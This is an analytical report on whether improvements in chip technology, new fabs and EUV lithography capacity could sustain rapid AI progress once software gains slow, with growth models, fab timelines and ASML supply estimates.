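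Present-day technology can't get near that. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, studied CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in nearly all of today's processors. A transistor needs more energy than Landauer's minimum to keep random thermal motion from flipping the bit. They estimated that one switch takes at least 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules in practice, and that a 4-bit operation takes 30 to 3,000 switches, depending mostly on how much of the circuitry is for control instead of arithmetic. If only switching used energy, the middle of the resulting range would be 1.9 × 10^16 4-bit operations per joule.

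Wires lower this figure because a chip has to charge a wire to send a signal along it, and the capacitance of a centimeter of wire has hardly changed in the past decade or two, even as transistors shrank. Reading one bit from memory already takes about 30 times as much energy as a whole 16-bit calculation. With wires and leaking current included, the estimate falls to 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, about 200 times better than the chips of 2023. Ho and colleagues aimed only to get within a factor of ten, so the possible improvement could be closer to 20-fold or 2,000-fold.

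A 200-fold improvement is between seven and eight doublings. At 40 percent a year, it would take about 16 years from 2023. Cumulative research would have to reach only 2.9 times its 2023 total if r were 5, or about 14 times if r were 2. A large AI workforce might do that much research quite quickly if experiments kept pace, and r for this kind of chip would then fall sharply. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a 200-fold gain equals a little over two years of growth at that rate.

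Cheaper manufacturing could still raise performance per dollar after energy efficiency levels off, but larger gains would need a different kind of device. One candidate is reversible computing, in which circuits keep enough information to run each step backward, so they don't have to erase bits and Landauer's limit doesn't apply. Ho and colleagues left it out of their estimate because engineers would have to redesign chips substantially. Moore's law is weak evidence about the returns to such research, since all 43 years of Bloom's data come from improving a technology that already worked.

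## Can hardware sustain an intelligence explosion when software gains slow?

Better chips, and more of them, could sustain AI progress after software gains slow. If AI labor can easily substitute for the other inputs to chip research, automating about a fifth of that research could be enough for progress to accelerate. If people, test wafers and factory schedules limit that research, hardware would bring steady gains at roughly today's pace.

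### The condition for explosive growth

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research that feed into one another. In the technological feedback loop, better software and better chips both increase the supply of AI labor, which can then improve either one. In the economic feedback loop, higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

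The condition takes the share of each sector's work that AI has automated, f, multiplies it by the sector's returns, r, and adds up the results:

f(software) × r(software) + f(hardware) × r(hardware) + f(general research) × r(general research) + f(production) × r(production) > 1

The examples below assume that r is about 1 for software, 5 for hardware (the estimate from Moore's law), 0.53 for research in the rest of the economy and 1 for production.

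To see why the condition works for hardware research, suppose chips become twice as good, so the same number of chips can run twice as much AI labor. If AI has automated 20 percent of hardware research, total research effort rises by 15 percent (2^0.2 = 1.15). With an r of 5, the next doubling of chip performance needs exactly that much more research than the last one, so progress continues at the same speed. If AI has automated more than 20 percent of the research, each doubling comes sooner than the one before.

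The table gives the break-even share for different combinations of sectors. The last column repeats the calculation with a hardware r of 2, which is about right if chip research has recently grown 15 percent a year.

| Where AI automates work | Share needed if hardware r is 5 | Share needed if hardware r is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 13 percent | 22 percent |
| Software and hardware research | 17 percent | 33 percent |
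| Hardware research alone | 20 percent | 50 percent |
| Software research alone | 100 percent | 100 percent |

In the model, a 20 percent automation share means that doubling AI labor raises total research effort by 15 percent. A tool can take over a fifth of an engineer's tasks without having that effect, for example if those tasks took little effort to begin with. Engineers have used software to lay out and simulate chips for decades, and chip progress did not accelerate.

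Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, which assumes that AI fully automates software research and does 5 percent of the work in the other sectors. Growth reaches a singularity, where the equations give an infinite value, within six years. With the values of r assumed above, the condition's sum for this simulation would be 1.33. Software contributes 1, which is only enough to break even, and hardware contributes 0.25, about three-quarters of the margin above 1.

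The same sum shows how far hardware automation could make up for weaker software gains. If r for software fell to 0.5, AI would need to automate between 8 and 9 percent of hardware research to bring the total back to 1. If software gains stopped altogether, AI would need to automate between 18 and 19 percent. Those shares are small given that AI already writes most of the code at leading AI companies, although developing an etching process is very different from writing code.

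There is some evidence on how close the software loop is to sustaining itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures AI progress in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. It calculates that with no growth in computing power or staff, progress would accelerate if each additional point raised research effort by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported in spring 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points that Claude models had gained since early 2025, that is about 9 percent a point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), below the 15 percent threshold.

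Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, so the true number was probably below 9 percent. They expect that number to rise, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are likely approaching the threshold. The calculation leaves out the hardware loops, which could cover part of the shortfall.

### Weak links

The sum above relies on an assumption about how well AI labor can replace other inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high if more of one input can easily make up for less of another. The baseline condition corresponds to an elasticity of 1. At that elasticity, if AI has automated 20 percent of hardware research and AI labor then grows a thousandfold, total research effort grows about fourfold (1000^0.2), and it would keep growing with more AI labor.

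Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that the elasticity is lower, around 0.5. Tasks are then "weak links", and the slowest ones limit the whole. If s is the share of costs that goes to the automated tasks and σ is the elasticity, doing those tasks infinitely well multiplies output by only

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, this is 1 / (1 − s). If 20 percent of hardware research were automated, unlimited AI labor would increase research effort by at most 25 percent. Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to the whole economy. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so infinitely productive software development would raise GDP by about 2 percent. They put all cognitive work at a third of GDP, so making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by half.

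They then simulate an economy that gradually automates both production and research. Growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but output per person is only 4 percent above its earlier trend by 2040 and 19 percent above it by 2060. A simpler formula helps explain why the gains come so slowly. If growth starts at rate g and the feedback has strength Φ, where anything above 1 is explosive, output becomes infinite after 1 / ((Φ − 1) × g) years. They estimate Φ at 1.4, but with growth starting at 1.4 percent a year, that takes 178 years.

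In the formula, the date also depends heavily on the starting speed. At 14 percent a year, the wait would be 18 years, and AI software and chips both improve much faster than that. The simulation takes its pace of automation from the American economy between 1950 and 2023, so it mainly shows what happens if AI resembles earlier machines. Its estimates of how many tasks machines had automated come from ChatGPT, and Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers are very preliminary. A further one-time increase of 25 percent in research productivity raises the gain achieved by 2040 from 4 percent to 22 percent.

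However, the weak-links argument doesn't need the slow simulation, only some part of chip research that can't speed up. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI keeps automating more tasks fast enough. With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort can reach at most 5 times its original level when AI has automated 80 percent of the work, 10 times at 90 percent and 100 times at 99 percent. Hardware's high r makes this easier. If each doubling of chip performance needs 15 percent more research, the part that AI hasn't automated has to shrink by only 13 percent per doubling to keep progress steady, for example from 20 percent of the work to a little over 17. For progress to accelerate, it has to shrink faster.

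This reply fails if a fixed share of the work can never be automated. If that share is 5 percent, research effort could never exceed 20 times its original level. In chip research, it might be the wait for test wafers. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would limit progress.

### Does AI research run out of computing power?

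A shortage of computing power for experiments can also slow software research. An AI company could have a million automated researchers and still make slow progress if they all had to wait for the same chips. But they might need fewer experiments if they chose better ones and tested ideas at a small scale first.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the two are good substitutes, companies should spend a larger share of their money on the one that has become relatively cheaper.

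The first estimate gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means researchers can substitute for computing power quite easily. The second counts experiments near the size of a leading model, which became more expensive because leading models grew faster than computing got cheaper. It gives an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

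The data aren't enough to tell which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and some of the pay figures come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used to train models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, correcting it would leave the elasticity unchanged, but if the true ratio rose or fell over the decade, the elasticity could change a lot.

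If the elasticity is below 1 and the stock of chips is fixed, software progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, and by enough that human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. An intelligence explosion would then need more computing power, and the hardware loops would have to start early.

More chips would relieve the shortage only if companies used them to run more experiments. If a company gets ten times as much computing power but also makes its leading model ten times as large, it can run no more full-scale experiments than before.

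### Why a fixed delay rules out infinity

The condition for explosive growth shows whether progress accelerates, but it doesn't include the time needed to print and install a chip. Ord uses an example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff to show why this delay matters. Suppose AI does all the research behind Moore's law, and the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then take only four years in total.

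The example works only because the generation time, the time one full turn of the loop takes, shrinks toward zero. If every generation takes two years, only five fit into a decade. Each adds a finite amount, so the total after ten years is finite no matter how large the steps are. If successive generations improve chips by factors of 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, growth is faster than exponential, and chips are about 2 billion times better after ten years. That would be an extraordinary explosion, even though chip performance never becomes infinite.

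Generation times that fall slowly don't produce a singularity either. If successive generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum grows without limit, so infinitely many generations can never be completed in a finite time. They would all fit into two years if they took 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Ord proves that a loop made of separate steps reaches infinity in finite time only if the generation times have a finite sum and the gains add up to infinity. These conditions don't require the gain per generation to grow.

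Suppose the fab in Solomonoff's example needs at least six months for each doubling. The first three doublings still take three and a half years, but after that computing speed grows fourfold each year. After ten years it would be about 65,000 times its starting value and still rising exponentially. Ord finds a similar path plausible for AI in general. Growth would speed up while machines replace human researchers, settle at a fast exponential rate once the generation time stops falling, and then flatten as the technology nears its limits.

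The simulation that reaches a singularity within six years therefore can't include a fixed minimum delay. The six years are better read as the time by which the model would have stopped describing real factories. Researchers who use such models generally don't expect infinite output, and a model can still be useful for the period before that.

### A software stall after three orders of magnitude

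Forethought describes a "bumpy" scenario in which software rapidly improves by about three orders of magnitude, then software gains slow and further progress comes from hardware.

AI takes over software research and the thinking in chip research on the same day. Software improves a thousandfold in the first year and then stops. Chip performance keeps growing by 1.6 times a year, and the number of chips doubles each year. Together, these trends raise total computing power 3.2 times a year, close to the recent rate of 3.3 times that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Experiments, which take up 40 percent of the time in chip research, don't get faster, so the research speeds up by at most 2.5 times. Results take two years to reach data centers, which means that faster research in years two and three produces better chips in years four and five. Those chips then improve by as much in two years as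 they normally would in five, or about tenfold. (The true figure would be a little lower, because each doubling needs more research than the last.)

| Period | Software | Chip performance | Number of chips | Effective compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000 times | 1.6 times | 2 times | about 3,200 times | about 1 month |
| Years 2 and 3 | no change | 2.6 times | 4 times | about 10 times | 7 months |
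| Years 4 and 5 | no change | 10 times | 4 times | about 40 times | 4.5 months |

After five years, effective compute is about 1.3 million times its starting value, compared with 100,000 times if the recent trend of tenfold growth a year had continued. The software burst puts AI 320 times ahead of that trend after one year, but the lead shrinks to about 30 times after three years and 13 times after five. Hardware keeps effective compute growing in this scenario, but more slowly than before the explosion, when it doubled every three and a half months.

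Shortening the two-year delay to one year would make the better chips available a year earlier. Chips wouldn't improve any faster after that, because experiments would still determine how fast research goes.

The outcome changes if AI can substitute thinking for experiments. At an elasticity of substitution of 1, a thousand times as much thinking could match a 63-fold expansion of chip research. Chips could improve a hundredfold in years four and five, and effective compute would double about every three months, slightly faster than the recent trend. But by then, chips would be near the limits of today's transistor technology.

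How much new chips help also depends on why software stalled. If there are no better algorithms left, new chips add only their own gain. But if better algorithms need larger training runs than the existing chips allow, new chips also make those algorithms usable. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either software quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. As long as compute is the smaller of the two, capability grows with the square of compute, so 40 times as much compute raises capability 1,600-fold.

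Some evidence points this way, since past improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. But that may be because researchers looked for methods that work at large scale, since their companies kept buying more chips. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers could look for methods that suit that stock.

### How much room each loop adds

Forethought has estimated how far each loop could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits, and the chance that the loop would accelerate. The last column of the table combines each loop with the ones in the rows above it. All the figures are very rough, and the probabilities again leave out human obstacles.

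| Loop | Room, in orders of magnitude | Running total | Chance of acceleration, this loop alone | Chance of acceleration, loops combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 | 12 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Chip technology | about 6 | 18 | 65 percent | 75 percent |
| Chip production | about 5 | 23 | 80 percent | 90 percent |

In Forethought's software estimate, five orders of magnitude come from matching the human brain's efficiency at learning. Forethought assumes that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10^29 calculations to train, while a brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. The other seven orders of magnitude come from a much less certain estimate of how far AI could surpass the brain's efficiency. The chip technology estimate is based on Landauer's limit, and the chip production estimate is based on the energy that people could capture on Earth.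 Collecting the sun's entire output from space would add nine more orders of magnitude to the production estimate.

If software progress stopped after three orders of magnitude, the total possible gain would fall from 23 orders of magnitude to 14, and hardware would account for 11 of them. Most of that gain would take a long time to reach. Chip production needs new fabs and power plants, and Forethought thinks the present kind of chip can deliver only about two of the six orders of magnitude in chip technology. That is less than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which Forethought estimates took about three.

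## How long does a new chip factory take?

A leading-edge fab takes about three to five years to go from the start of construction to full output. Robots could speed up the construction, but much of the time goes into waiting for machines and learning to make chips with few defects.

In April 2026 C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up production (Nenni, *TSMC to Elon Musk*, 2026). Wei was answering questions about a possible competitor, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty, but TSMC's own schedules are mostly similar. He gave a longer figure of five to seven years for A14, a future manufacturing process, but that includes developing the process, which later fabs can copy (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

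### From empty land to working chips

The first step is to find a site. A fab needs a large plot with very little vibration, a skilled workforce, a nearby airport, around five million gallons of water a day and as much electricity as 50,000 homes, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021). Manufacturers often buy more land than they need at first, so later fabs on the same site can skip much of this work.

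Next, crews put up the shell and install the power, piping and air handling. The chips are made in a cleanroom, where filters keep out dust that could ruin them. Before any tools arrive, engineers check that the cleanroom's temperature, pressure and humidity stay stable. At TSMC's third fab in Arizona, construction had begun by January 2026 and the first tools should arrive in September 2027, so this stage will take at least 20 months there.

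Most tools take hours or days to install and tune, according to 3DTested's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US*, but lithography machines take much longer. VerWey notes that a single EUV machine travels in 40 freight containers. Engineers then get all the tools working together and run test wafers until the line reliably makes good chips, a stage called qualification. According to a press report on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum, Wei said installation and qualification together usually take about a year.

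Production then starts at a low volume, and engineers add tools and raise the yield, the share of chips that work. In a simple model, defects land on the wafer at random and any defect ruins a chip. The yield is then e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the area of the chip. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, about 90 percent of one-square-centimeter phone chips work, but only 45 percent of AI chips eight times that size. Halving the defects would raise the AI chip's yield to 67 percent, so the same wafers would give about half again as many good chips. (Actual yields can be higher, because designers add spare circuits that can replace faulty ones.)

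Some of this learning happens before a new fab opens. By July 2026, TSMC's A14 process had a yield of close to 90 percent on a test memory chip, although volume production will not start until 2028.

Most of the money for a new fab goes into tools. TSMC's proposed fab in Brazos County, Texas, would cost $22.6 billion, including $14 billion for tools and equipment (Downing, 2026, *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*). TSMC would spend most of the tool money in 2030, a year before production starts.

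### Taiwan and Arizona

VerWey compared 635 new chip factories from 1990 to 2020. On average, 682 days passed between the start of construction and the start of production, not counting permits and planning beforehand.

| Region | Average days from construction start to production |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
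| Americas | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

The average time to build a fab in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 days in the 2010s, when Taiwan's average was 642 days and China's was 675. The American average for the 2010s covers only 22 fabs, and fabs vary in size and complexity, so differences between the fabs may explain part of the nine-month gap with Taiwan.

TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020, and the market research firm TrendForce reports that the plant fell a year behind schedule. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first fab was ramping up production and contributing to profits by July 2026.

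TSMC's second Arizona fab is running ahead of schedule. TSMC had planned to start volume production there in 2028, but Focus Taiwan (2026) reports that it moved the date to the second half of 2027 after American customers asked it to hurry. *台积电法说会* (张), a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, gives the date as the third quarter of 2027. By the time of the call, TSMC had finished the building and was installing the tools.

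Expanding an existing site in Taiwan can be even faster. In the October call, TSMC announced an additional 3-nanometer fab in Tainan that should reach volume production in the first half of 2028, at most about 20 months after the announcement. ("3-nanometer" names a manufacturing generation, and lower numbers are newer.) The site already has utilities and trained staff, and TSMC may have begun preparing before the call.

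Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports that an American fab also takes twice as long to build as a Taiwanese one. If tools cost about the same everywhere, only the building can cost twice as much. Tools make up 62 percent of the Texas budget and the building the other 38 percent, so if the building cost half as much in Taiwan, the whole fab would be about a fifth cheaper.

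### The fabs under way in 2026

TSMC is building nearly 20 plants at once, 13 in Taiwan and the rest abroad, including packaging plants as well as fabs that print circuits. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026) reports that this is four to five times the company's usual number. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, and its total planned investment in Arizona has reached $265 billion. The latest $100 billion of that should pay for at least four more fabs at up to $25 billion each, close to the cost of the Texas plan.

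In *89 fabs by 2030, 50 more by 2035*, Han (2026) reports that the industry association SEMI counts nearly 89 fabs planned or under construction for 2026 to 2030 and expects companies to plan another 50 for 2030 to 2035. The 89 fabs average about 18 a year, slightly fewer than the 20 or so a year in VerWey's data. The two counts may use different definitions of a fab, and companies may cancel some of the planned ones. But new fabs tend to be larger and more expensive than older ones, so the number of fabs doesn't reliably show how much capacity the industry is adding.

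The table shows some of the main projects. Samsung's date comes from Rißka's *TSMC, Samsung und Intel*, and the status of the fifth Arizona fab comes from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

| Project | Latest status | Start of production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Tainan, 3-nanometer fab | on schedule | first half of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | building complete, tools going in | third quarter of 2027 |
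| Samsung Texas | nearing completion in June 2026 | 2027 |
| TSMC Tainan, additional 3-nanometer fab | new in October 2026 | first half of 2028 |
| TSMC Japan, second fab | on schedule | 2028 |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | under construction, tools due September 2027 | no date found in company plans |
| TSMC Arizona, fourth fab | site preparation in July 2026 | no date found in company plans |
| TSMC Arizona, fifth fab | groundbreaking on December 4, 2026 | no public date |
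| TSMC Brazos County, Texas | proposal | 2031 |

The most ambitious newcomer is Terafab, a project by Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla to make AI chips for robots, cars and data centers in space. In August 2026 the companies chose a site in Grimes, Texas, where they plan a building of 100 million square feet (Stimson, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla choose Texas for AI chip manufacturing plant*). The $16.8 billion cost reported in *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (ABC News, 2026) is less than that of TSMC's Texas plan, so the money could equip only a small part of such a building. *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) describes a larger vision costing $119 billion, with test chips in 2027 and a 2028 timeline for the project.

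Crews had poured some of Terafab's foundations by late September, as Jin (2026) reports in *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*. Counting from then, VerWey's worldwide average would put first production in mid-2028, and the recent American average would put it in spring 2029. Those averages come largely from companies that already knew how to make chips. An analyst cited in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) expects Terafab to take five to ten years. TSMC's experience could shorten that. The two sides are discussing a partnership, but Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any shared fab.

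### Which delays could automation shorten?

Automation would help some stages much more than others, depending on whether a stage is limited mainly by labor, planning, tool supply or the time the manufacturing steps take.

| Stage | Typical time | Main limit | Possible effect of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site, utilities and permits | varies widely | planning | AI prepares designs and applications faster |
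| Shell and cleanroom | one to two years | labor | robots work day and night |
| Tool delivery | depends on the queue | tool supply | small until toolmakers expand |
| Installation and qualification | about a year | labor, then process time | robots connect tools faster |
| Ramp-up and yield | one to two years | process time and tool supply | AI learns more from each wafer |

Construction is the clearest opportunity to save time. AsiaAI.FYI reports that TSMC's expansion is short of workers as well as tools, and robots could make up for the missing workers. The difference in construction times between Taiwan and the United States also suggests that builders could save months through better organization alone. Some steps would still have to happen in order, since builders can't test a cleanroom until it has walls and air handling.

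Planning delays come partly from caution. Wei said customers give him their honest forecasts, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because the combined total is too high. TSMC therefore checks the progress of its customers' data centers so that its chips don't end up in storage. Better forecasts might let TSMC commit sooner, but a mistake could still leave it with a $20 billion fab and too few orders. Permits can also add delays, and AI can't make officials approve them faster.

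Process time is harder to shorten. If a test wafer takes three months to pass through the fab, engineers can complete only four rounds of changes per year to an early step. Modern fabs already move wafers between machines automatically, so adding robots would save little time. Choosing experiments better and letting test wafers skip the queues would help.

Suppose a company with a site ready starts construction and orders tools on the same day. Construction takes 20 months, the tools take 18 months to arrive, installation and qualification take 12, and the ramp-up takes 18. Installation can start only when both the building and the tools are ready, so the fab reaches full output after 20 + 12 + 18 = 50 months.

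| Change | Installation starts | Production starts | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | month 20 | month 32 | month 50 |
| Robots halve construction | month 18 | month 30 | month 48 |
| Robots halve construction and tools arrive in 10 months | month 10 | month 22 | month 40 |
| AI halves the ramp-up | month 20 | month 32 | month 41 |

Round-the-clock robot crews would finish the building ten months early, but the company would save only two months overall because it would then wait eight months for its tools. Halving the ramp-up would bring full output forward by nine months. Since the company already sells some chips during the ramp-up, the extra output would equal about four and a half months of full production if output rises steadily.

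The usual statistics count from groundbreaking, so they could make robot construction look more useful than it is. The company in the example could order its tools and wait eight months before breaking ground, so that the building and the tools were ready together. The time from groundbreaking to first production would fall from 32 months to 22, but the time from the company's decision to first production would fall only from 32 to 30.

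Robots could still help the chip production loop by letting companies build more fabs at once. If a shortage of workers limited a company to 20 projects, robot crews might let it start 40. Each fab would take almost as long as before, but the next round of construction would add twice as much capacity if toolmakers could equip all 40 fabs.

### More chips from existing fabs

Manufacturers can raise output sooner by modifying existing fabs than by building new ones. TSMC is converting 5-nanometer tools in Taiwan to make 3-nanometer chips. Rißka reports that it is also upgrading even older lines and sending some of the old equipment to a plant in Germany. According to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company also plans to close two fabs that use smaller, older wafer sizes and use the space for advanced production.

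Sales figures suggest that existing fabs can add a lot of output. The 3-nanometer process brought in 25 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 33 percent in the third, while total revenue grew from $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion. So 3-nanometer revenue grew by roughly 70 percent in half a year, before any of the new 3-nanometer fabs had opened. Higher prices and tools that TSMC had ordered earlier for existing buildings may each explain part of the increase.

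Converting a line takes capacity away from older chips, which cars and other products may still need. Improving yield avoids this, but a fab where 67 percent of the chips already work can raise its output by at most half this way.

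## Does chipmaking equipment cap the growth of computing power?

Chipmaking equipment doesn't yet cap the growth of computing power, but it probably would within a few years if computing power kept growing at the recent rate. ASML's EUV lithography machines matter most, since several companies compete to make the tools that etch, coat and clean wafers. The existing EUV machines could make several times as many AI chips as they do now, because they are mostly used to make chips for phones, PCs and other products. But under ASML's plans, the number of EUV machines would grow by only about 30 percent a year, while the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by 150 percent a year.

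### How an EUV machine works

The smallest feature a lithography machine can print is about

k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the process and is about 0.3 at best. The best older machines, called immersion DUV, use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometers and have an NA of 1.35, so they can print features of about 43 nanometers. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Standard EUV machines, with an NA of 0.33, can print features of about 12 nanometers, and the newer High NA machines, at 0.55, about 7.

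EUV light is difficult to make. The machine shoots about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber, and a powerful laser hits each droplet twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet and the second turns it into plasma, which gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the whole light path is in a vacuum and the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70 percent of the light, so after ten mirrors about 3 percent is left (0.7^10). The light-sensitive coating on the wafer needs a certain dose, so a brighter source lets the machine work faster.

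The lasers in ASML's EUV machines come from Trumpf and the mirrors from Carl Zeiss, both German companies. ASML's Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon also worked on EUV but gave up before they had a commercial product. A new competitor would need many years of development and its own source of mirrors to enter a market of fewer than a hundred machines a year. ASML can't easily find a second supplier for such parts either. According to the blog longform.social, ASML considers second sources uneconomical and had lent Zeiss €1.9 billion by the end of 2025, largely to expand production.

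### ASML's output and orders

ASML sold 300 new lithography machines of all kinds in 2025, down from 380 in 2024 (ASML, 2026). Its revenue still rose 16 percent, to €32.7 billion, helped by sales of its most expensive machines. EUV machines brought in €11.6 billion, according to the newsletter chippub. At the end of the year, ASML had €38.8 billion of unfilled orders. EUV machines accounted for €25.5 billion of that, more than two years of sales at the 2025 rate.

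In July 2026 ASML expected to ship about 65 standard EUV machines that year and to increase its EUV revenue by about 45 percent. If prices and the mix of models stayed the same, this implies that ASML shipped about 45 machines in 2025, at roughly €250 million each. ASML plans to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85 machines, and is looking into another 30 percent increase for 2028, which would bring it to about 110 machines.

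Chipmakers want more than that. By the end of March 2026, TSMC's estimate of how many tools it would need was 1.5 times its late-2025 estimate, and by July it was 1.9 times, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months*. TSMC's planned capital spending for 2026 rose by only about 15 percent. Some of the extra tools may be cheap, or TSMC may pay for them in later years.

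In October ASML said that its planned capacity would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said some customers were already interested in ordering machines for 2029 and 2030. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that such interest is not a completed sale and that forecasts can change before delivery. ASML is nevertheless studying a larger expansion for 2028 and will raise prices from 2027, as Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment* reports.

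### From machines to gigawatts

Estimating how many AI chips the EUV machines built in one year could make starts with how many wafers each machine can finish. A machine's speed in wafers per hour times its working hours per year gives the number of EUV passes it can make in a year. Each wafer needs many passes, so dividing that total by the passes per wafer gives the number of finished wafers.

ASML rates its current EUV machine at 230 wafers an hour. The hardest layers need more light than such ratings are based on, so the machine might average 100 wafers an hour over 6,000 hours a year, about 70 percent of the time. A 3-nanometer logic wafer needs perhaps 20 EUV passes.

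A wafer holds about 60 pieces of silicon of the largest size. If two-thirds of them work and each AI chip uses two, the wafer yields 20 AI chips. The servers also need processors and network chips, which reduces this to about 15. At eight memory stacks per AI chip and 12 layers per stack, those 15 chips use 1,440 pieces of memory silicon, or about three memory wafers. Each memory wafer needs five EUV passes and the first wafer needs 20, for a total of 35 passes per 15 AI chips.

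| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EUV passes a year | 65 machines × 100 wafers × 6,000 hours | 39 million |
| Logic wafers, with matching memory | 39 million ÷ 35 | 1.1 million |
| AI chips | 1.1 million × 15 | 17 million |
| Power, with servers and cooling | 17 million × 2 kilowatts | 33 gigawatts |

The 65 machines that ASML is shipping in 2026 could therefore make 33 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. Each machine could make about 260,000 chips a year, worth nearly $8 billion at an assumed $30,000 a chip, so AI companies can easily afford to pay more for the machines.

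For comparison, AI's current use can be estimated from the growth of its computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world's stock of AI computing power in January at the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so about 10 million H100 equivalents were added that year. If additions grew 2.5 times in 2026, they would come to 25 million. Google's recent TPUs average about 2.5 H100 equivalents each, based on the shipments in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If other new chips are similar, 25 million H100 equivalents is 10 million chips, or about 20 gigawatts. By the same arithmetic as in the table, making them would take about 40 EUV machines.

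Some of these inputs are guesses, and the result could be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction. It fits reasonably well with the estimate that the four leading American designers used only about 11 percent of the most advanced logic wafers.

### When would AI need every machine?

*Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), published by Epoch AI in January, estimates that AI computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since 2022, or grown 3.3 times a year, with a 90 percent range of 2.7 to 4.1 times. Epoch AI's October estimate is a doubling every nine months since 2024, or 2.5 times a year. The January estimate includes 2023, when quarterly additions to capacity grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin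 chips.

Some of this growth can come from getting more computing power out of each wafer. If computing power per wafer grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, in line with the energy efficiency of AI chips, AI needs about 1.8 times as many wafers each year as the year before at the slower growth rate and 2.4 times as many at the faster one.

The table counts the roughly 300 EUV machines ASML had shipped by the end of 2025 as 200 new ones, on the assumption that they can do the same work. ASML's assumed shipments are 65 machines in 2026, 85 in 2027, and 110 a year from 2028 on. Chips from a new production line take more than a year to reach the market after the lithography machine arrives, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*, so each year's figure includes only machines shipped in earlier years.

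| Year | Machines at work | Share AI needs at 2.5 times a year | Share AI needs at 3.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 200 | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| 2027 | 265 | 27 percent | 36 percent |
| 2028 | 350 | 36 percent | 63 percent |
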